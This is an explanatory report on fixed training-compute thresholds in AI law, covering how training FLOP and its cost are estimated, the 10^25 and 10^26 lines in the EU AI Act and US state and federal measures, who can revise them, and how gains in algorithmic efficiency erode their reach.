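# Fixed and falling training-compute thresholds in AI regulation

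## Training compute and why laws use it as a trigger

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in an AI law. A developer that uses more than that number to train a model takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and guarding it against theft. The EU AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office, set it at 10^26, and later state laws use the same number.

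Lawmakers wanted to separate the few most capable general-purpose models from the rest, and the number of operations used in training looked like a workable way to do it. But the threshold stays fixed while developers learn to get the same ability out of fewer operations, chips improve, and the largest firms spend more on each generation of models. People therefore disagree about whether the threshold should fall over time, rise with the largest training runs, or be replaced by a test of the firm or of the model itself.

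### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's computers run text through the model in tokens (words or pieces of words), compare the model's guess at each next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to make later guesses slightly better. All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Each calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. This total is easy to confuse with chip speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; chip speed is then the car's speed.

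For the kind of network behind today's language models, a short formula gives the total fairly well:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Working back from the error to see how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, chiefly those that relate tokens to one another. If a model uses only part of its network for each token (a "mixture of experts"), N should include only the parameters in use.

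Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the dimensions of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The same network trained on only 4 trillion tokens would use 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, but it would be a worse model.

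A developer knows N and D before training starts. After the run, the developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the operations each performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take one A100 about 3,600 years.

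Neither method determines what to include in the total. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, and leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. The preamble to the EU Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pretraining, and that a new count for every fine-tuned version would burden many firms for little gain. They also note that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that the highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. This last reason holds only as long as developers keep training models as they did up to 2024.

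### From operations to chip-hours and dollars

Chips run below their top speed during training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The Nvidia H100, an older chip still commonly used as a benchmark for prices, has a nominal speed of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, and 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $14 million.

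Two dollars an hour is now too low for an H100. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, traced the price of one-year H100 contracts from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected newer chips to push it down. By mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the latest figure, $2.95 for the week to 28 November. These figures measure somewhat different things and are not directly comparable, but prices clearly rose over the year. The rise may already be reversing, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described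 a sudden surplus of supply in the last weeks of November.

| Training run | H100-hours | Cost at $2.00 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU line) | 7 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (worked example) | 25 million | $50 million | $74 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (US line) | 69 million | $139 million | $205 million |

Published estimates of what the same amount of compute costs differ considerably, usually because of assumptions that are easy to miss. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost only $7 million. They assumed a rent of $1.80 per chip per hour, which they call rather optimistic, but the rent explains little of the gap. To reach $7 million at that price, each chip would have to perform about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 70% of its nominal speed, which is hard to achieve in a large cluster.

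Rental prices probably also overstate what the biggest developers pay, because those developers mostly own their chips or rent them on private terms. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on cloud rental rates were about twice as large, on average, as estimates based on the cost of the hardware. So a run at the European threshold might cost a large laboratory nearer $10 million and a newcomer renting on the open market $20 million. Both would also have to pay for salaries, failed runs and preliminary experiments.

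### Why regulators chose compute

The case for compute starts with scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss (the size of its prediction errors) falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase training compute, data and parameters. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability. More able models pose greater risks because they are more useful to someone who means harm and because more people will come to depend on them. Other quantities also track ability, some of them better than compute does, but Heim and Koessler favor compute largely for practical reasons.

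Laws use training compute as a trigger because it is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. By contrast, scores on capability tests go out of date as models improve, and the quality of training data has no single scale.

A developer can also know a model's training compute in advance. A leading training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so firms carefully estimate its size when budgeting. Regulators can therefore impose duties that apply during training, such as strong security against theft of the model, before there is a finished model to test.

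Outsiders can check training compute. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Testing a model's abilities may require much closer access.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, because cost rises in step with compute. A developer who cannot pay for 10^25 operations will not be subject to a rule that starts there. How many developers this spares depends on the price. Most university groups could not pay $20 million, but a well-funded start-up could.

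Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. With a given set of methods, a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker model, whereas a firm might deliberately lower its score on a particular benchmark without giving up much real ability. This argument depends on the methods staying the same. They accept that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any level of ability, but they class this as natural progress, not evasion. That seems right about developers' motives, but it makes little difference to the regulator, because a model of the kind the threshold was meant to catch still ends up below it without anyone breaking a rule.

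Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and defenders of compute thresholds do not claim that it measures danger. In Heim and Koessler's account, compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Ability can jump even when loss falls gradually. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during the development of GPT-3, models could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which performance rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and on how well hospitals, banks or power grids withstand an attack.

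They want the compute threshold to serve as a first filter. A developer that crosses it would have to notify the authorities, evaluate the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A few precautions could apply as soon as the threshold is crossed, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other fields use thresholds this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates, and the number of users only indicates which platforms to examine.

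The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, because their developers only have to do some paperwork and tests before the models are cleared. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models, since a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage, which has better tools for assessing risk. How often dangerous models are missed depends on how the threshold changes relative to the technology.

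### Three trends that move models across a fixed line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year. The compute used to train leading language models has grown faster, by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). At that pace, the largest runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 17 months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, fifty times the European threshold of 10^25.

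Compute can grow faster than spending because of the second trend, hardware price-performance, which is the number of operations a dollar buys. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have improved on this measure by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Multiplying the 3.5-fold annual growth in spending by 1.49 gives annual compute growth of about 5.2 times. A shortage can outweigh the hardware trend for a year or more, as the rise in H100 rents during 2026 suggests, so the price of crossing a threshold can rise even while chips improve. Over a decade, shortages would probably not offset the improvement in chips.

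The third trend is algorithmic efficiency. With better network designs, training procedures and use of data, a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an older estimate that the gains are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months.

Rising budgets and cheaper computation push more models over a fixed threshold, including, in time, models from firms outside the frontier. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers train capable models with less compute. If the compute needed to match a given model halves every nine months, a developer could match the model that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP with 1.8 × 10^25 after nine months and 0.9 × 10^25 after eighteen, which is below the European threshold. The law would still apply to the original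 model but not to the equally capable new one. Leading firms rarely use such savings to train the same model with less compute, since they can train a better one with the same amount. The capable models that stay below the threshold are therefore more likely to come from developers slightly behind the leaders.

A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict and too lax at once, and correcting one fault makes the other worse. Lowering it to cover the efficient models also brings in many more small developers, and raising it to exempt those developers also exempts more capable models. Heim and Koessler favour regular updates but concede that the direction in which the threshold should move "is not obvious". Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models above the threshold pose little risk would be a reason to raise it, as would a growing number of small firms that can hardly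 bear the compliance costs.

Legislators have five designs to choose from, and they can combine them:

- A static threshold is a compute number that stays in force until someone amends it.
- A ratcheting threshold comes down over time, by formula or by repeated decision, to offset gains in efficiency.
- A frontier-relative threshold sits at some fraction of the largest training run to date, so it usually rises.
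- A developer gate adds a condition about the firm, such as its annual revenue or research spending, which must hold as well.
- A capability-based trigger takes effect when a model reaches a measured level of ability, whatever its training compute.

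## The fixed thresholds in law and who can change them

Every compute threshold now in law is fixed, but who can change it varies by jurisdiction. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold without a new law. In California and Illinois, an agency can only recommend changes to the legislature. A bill before the US Congress would let a federal official raise the US threshold but not lower it.

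### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Both numbers date from late 2023. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, required companies to report to the Department of Commerce if they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. Such models are usually far smaller than general language models, but they might help someone design a pathogen.

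The order also required owners to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at their nominal speed. At 40% of its maximum, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

These numbers applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary then had to update regularly. The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The number stayed in use after the revocation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, calls it the reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act, who were working on their own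 chapter at about the same time as the order.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading public model for most of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The American threshold was therefore about five times the compute of the largest known model. The European threshold, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, was about half of GPT-4's compute, so it covered GPT-4 and very few other models. One of these was Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in the same week as the European agreement, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations.

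Lawmakers picked 10^25 and 10^26 operations as round numbers near the best models they knew of, or a little beyond them. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at those levels, so the purpose of the thresholds is open to interpretation. They should rise if they are meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced, since Grok 4 took roughly 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. They should fall if they are meant to cover every model at least as capable as GPT-4, because developers can now reach that level with less compute. Most of the laws are aimed more at the most advanced models, which makes lowering the thresholds harder to justify under the laws' own terms.

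### The European Union's presumption

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses compute as a proxy for these capabilities, and under *Article 51* the law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

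The provider, usually the firm that developed the model, must then evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. An open-source licence exempts smaller general-purpose models from some paperwork but does not remove any of these duties.

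Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. Since developers plan the size of a large run in advance, the deadline can easily fall before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must show this itself, and according to the Commission the extra duties apply until the provider learns that its argument has succeeded.

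The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the criteria for designation, begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. In a separate set of answers on the Act, the Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment after six months.

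Designation is the Act's main way to cover a capable model that took little compute to train, but it works one model at a time, and the Commission has to find each model first. On a literal reading of Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, even below 10^25, but the FAQ ties notification to the compute threshold. A provider whose model is below the threshold could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to notify.

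The Commission can change the number itself through a delegated act, a measure it can issue alone within limits set by the parent law. *Article 97* gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it, according to the text of *Article 97* on activeMind.legal. A new number would take effect three to six months after the Commission adopted it, unless both institutions said early that they would not object.

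The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does not specify a direction, and the Commission could defend either raising or lowering the number. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the Commission describes the aim of an update as making sure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models", which is a reason to raise it. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, adds that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks.

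Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross 10^25 within months.

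The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended much of the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the training-compute threshold of 10^25. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains that figure. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to the National Law Review, not those for general-purpose models.

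### The lower European lines

A model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations can still count as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The Act gives no number for this, so the European Commission (2025) supplied one in guidelines that July. The test is whether training used more than 10^23 operations and whether the model can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. According to the FAQ, this amount of compute is typical of a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model of that size would reach 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

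The 10^23 figure is only indicative. A model above it may fall outside the definition if it can do just one narrow task, and a versatile model below it may still qualify. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), smaller variants also qualify if the larger model behind them met the test, so a developer cannot avoid the definition by releasing only a compact version.

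Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, one-third is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. For a model trained with 10^23, it is about 3.3 × 10^22. The same fine-tuning job can therefore make a firm a provider if the original model is small but not if it is large. In most cases, the new provider has to document only its own changes.

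The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it can revise both the 10^23 figure and the one-third rule by issuing new ones, without action by the Parliament or the Council.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets two levels of duty. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it releases one, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a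 safety framework and send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The first set of duties applies regardless of revenue, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

Only the Legislature can change either number. The Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and report its recommendations to the Legislature. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as the purposes of the state law allow. These requirements favor compute and revenue over capability test scores.

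The department must also consider how to keep the definition of a frontier model on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which favors a definition that follows the frontier. The law's opening findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, but leave that problem to additional legislation.

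An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the removal of this power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Another concession raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

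Under the deleted clause, which CSIS quotes, the Attorney General could only have proposed covering developers with fewer resources or well behind the frontier. If the Attorney General found that these developers could create substantial catastrophic risk, the law would have required a report and a proposal to the Legislature, and covering them would have taken a new law. CSIS compares this with the European power to designate small models, but notes that the Californian route would have been much longer. The difference seems larger than that, because the Commission can make the decision itself.

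New York's definition is now almost the same as California's, but it began differently. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute cost at least $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, drops the cost conditions and the distillation provision and uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

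CSIS suggests that legislators dropped the distillation clause because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models, but the governor's wish to align with California seems enough to explain the change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and presents aligning with California as the answer. Either way, New York gave up the only clause in an enacted state law aimed at capable models that are cheap to train.

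New York gives an agency more authority. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes these as rules to implement the Act. An agency implementing a statute usually can't replace a number written into it, so changing the threshold probably still takes a vote of the legislature. The office might be able to decide how developers calculate their compute, which would matter to a firm close to the 10^26 threshold.

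Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that its thresholds closely track those of the other two states. The main addition is that developers above $500 million must have a yearly audit by an outside firm. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028. Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the state's emergency management agency reports each year from 2029 and may recommend changes to the law but cannot make them.

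### What SB 1047 would have allowed

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given an agency real control over the threshold. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model would have come under the law at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the European one-third rule would set a similar compute threshold.

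From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to reset both compute thresholds every year by regulation, subject to approval by a new nine-member board. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required the agency to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. Because this standard was based on danger, it could have justified lowering the thresholds even while the largest training runs grew. If the agency missed its deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

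The agency could not, however, have changed the dollar conditions, which rose only with inflation. These would have limited the effect of lowering the compute threshold. At $2.95 per H100-hour, $100 million pays for about 4.9 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt because it cost less than $100 million. Cutting the threshold below about half its original value would have covered more models only if compute became more expensive.

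Newsom objected in his SB 1047 veto message, quoted by CSIS, that the bill regulated only the most expensive models and that smaller, specialized ones could prove just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses the 10^26 threshold, without SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold or yearly reset.

### A federal number that could only rise

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, would bring the same number into federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prints it as 10 × 26, evidently a typesetting error, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives 10^26. The bill has three levels, with the money measured over the preceding 36 months:

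- Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report safety incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also retain a licensed outside body to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

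A new Under Secretary of Commerce could increase the compute and financial thresholds by regulation. The official would have to review them every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

The standard for these reviews may require changes that the Under Secretary has no power to make. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, considering advances in algorithmic efficiency. If a review found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the threshold should be halved under the bill's standard, but the Under Secretary could not halve it. Lowering it to 10^25, the threshold Anthropic has proposed, would take another Act of Congress.

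Other parts of the bill make this more serious. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend only frontier models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, so the emergency power would not cover models below the 10^26 threshold either. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. States therefore could not easily compensate for a federal threshold that had become too high.

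In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What each rule counts

Two rules with the same threshold can cover different models if they count compute differently. California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification by the developer. Suppose a firm uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, but the model would fall below it if only pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler prefer.

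The European Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble includes the generation of synthetic data. The American texts do not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses one model to write training text for another, the operations used to write that text clearly count in Europe but may not count in California. The European text refers only to floating-point operations, while the American laws also count integer operations, so a developer could not get under the American threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

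California's definition also protects small firms that build on large models. A firm that fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But the firm is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. The wording in Illinois and in the federal bill is less explicit but probably leads to the same result.

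| Rule | Compute number | Main duties | Compute counted | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | All training, including fine-tuning and synthetic data | Commission, up or down, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| EU guidelines of 2025 | 10^23; one-third of the original for modified models | Documentation and copyright policy | Cumulative training compute | Commission, by new guidelines |
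| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the Department of Commerce | Training compute, without further detail | Secretary of Commerce |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework above $500 million revenue | Original run and later modifications | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California | Definitions aligned with California | Probably only the legislature |
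| Illinois Act | 10^26 | Similar to California, with yearly audits above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 and $100 million; 3 × 10^25 and $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, audits | Initial training and fine-tuning, each with its own line | State agency, every year from 2027 |
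| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Reports, with more duties for larger firms | Same as California | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only |

### How often the numbers have changed

No authority is known to have changed any of these compute numbers after adopting it. The executive order's figures lasted just under 15 months and ended with the order. The European number is still the one negotiators agreed on in December 2023. American legislators reused the order's 10^26 in SB 1047, SB 53, the New York and Illinois measures, and the federal bill, but they repeatedly rewrote the conditions around it. They replaced the compute-cost condition with a revenue condition, raised the revenue threshold fivefold, and added distilled models and later removed them.

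For the states, this is weak evidence of neglect, because their laws are new and the first deadline for a review is in January 2027. The evidence is stronger for the European Commission, which has had the power to change its threshold since August 2024 and a legal duty to do so when necessary. Governments and experts have both asked it to use that power, but two years later the threshold was still 10^25.

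## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations stay fixed, but the models a developer can build with that much compute improve every year. How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends on the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers have estimated that gain in several ways, and their estimates differ enough to change what a legislature should do.

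### The decay formula

Suppose a certain ability takes C₀ operations to train today, and better methods cut the compute it needs by a factor of g every year. After t years, the same ability takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

After three years at g = 3, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. At g = 6, it takes 10^26 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^23. Both figures are below the European threshold, the second by a factor of more than twenty.

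| Yearly gain g | Time for the compute needed to halve | Compute needed after one year | After three years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 months | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

Errors in g compound. Someone who believes g is 3 when it is 6 will be wrong by a factor of 2 after one year, 8 after three years and 32 after five.

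By the same formula, a model trained three years from now at the threshold of 10^26 operations would take 2.7 × 10^27 operations to train with today's methods if g is 3, or 2.2 × 10^28 if g is 6. These larger numbers are effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. A fixed threshold rises by a factor of g every year in effective compute, so a legislature that leaves it unchanged exempts more capable models each year.

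Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure three years ago, in October 2023. Nobody had trained a model with that much compute at the time, so the order was aimed at a hypothetical ability, the one that 10^26 operations would have produced with 2023 methods. If g has averaged between 3 and 6 since then, developers can now reach that ability with between 1/27 and about 1/200 of the compute.

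This calculation assumes that g is the same every year and the same for small training runs as for large ones. There are reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Estimating g from past models

The best-known earlier estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 published results of language models on two standard bodies of text, WikiText and the Penn Treebank, from 2012 to 2023. They added terms to an ordinary scaling law that let each parameter and token become more effective each year, and estimated the yearly increase that best fitted the results.

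By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. But the uncertainty interval on the halving time runs from roughly 2 to 22 months, so g could be anything from 1.5 to 64. After three years, an ability that first required 10^26 operations could require anywhere from 3.8 × 10^20 to 3.2 × 10^25. The fast end is hard to believe, because at that rate anyone could by now rebuild GPT-4 for less than $20 of chip time. The slow end is more plausible, and would mean that the 10^26 threshold has lost only about two-thirds of its original reach.

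The interval is wide partly because the data are noisy, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge, and partly because newer models have usually also been larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and date on the loss statistically. The researchers still found that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms to the overall improvement in that period.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes a later estimate using test scores instead of loss. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly, so the paper combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value, and the model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between the two.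 Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test by using other models that share tests with each of them.

Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* is based on the same framework. On the framework's scale, the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To estimate g, the researchers combined the capability values with estimates of training compute and calculated how much of the improvement extra compute could explain. They attributed the rest to better software, which they estimated gives a gain of about sixfold a year.

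Overestimating the compute of recent models leads to an underestimate of g. As a rough example, if training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, or about 1.5 factors of ten. An improvement of 0.6 units a year then means that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 0.4 units. If compute had really grown only threefold a year, and each tenfold increase still added 0.4 units, efficiency would have to grow tenfold a year to produce the same improvement.

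The sixfold figure is about twice the earlier one, but the two estimates measure different things. Loss on plain text reflects only what a model learns in pretraining, while benchmark scores also improve with later training and with longer reasoning at the time of use. The benchmark figure is more useful for a law concerned with what models can do, but it could be biased by the choice of benchmarks, and developers train with well-known benchmarks in mind.

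### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, directly tested the assumption that g is the same at every scale. The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that was right, removing the main innovations of those years from a modern model should make it thousands of times less efficient. The researchers removed them one at a time in small models and could account for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations described in the literature contributed less than another factor of 10, so the total was below 100.

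Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the gap with further experiments on models of different sizes. They compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew as training compute increased. By extrapolating that trend to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The gains from many of the other innovations depended little on scale.

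A gain of 6,930 times over eleven years is about 2.2 times a year, while a gain of less than 100 times is at most about 1.5 times a year. So there may be no single g, since methods improved slowly over that period for people training small models and much faster for people training large ones.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factof only 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. An ability that once took 10^25 operations to train would then take 2.5 × 10^24, while what a student can do on a few chips would barely change.

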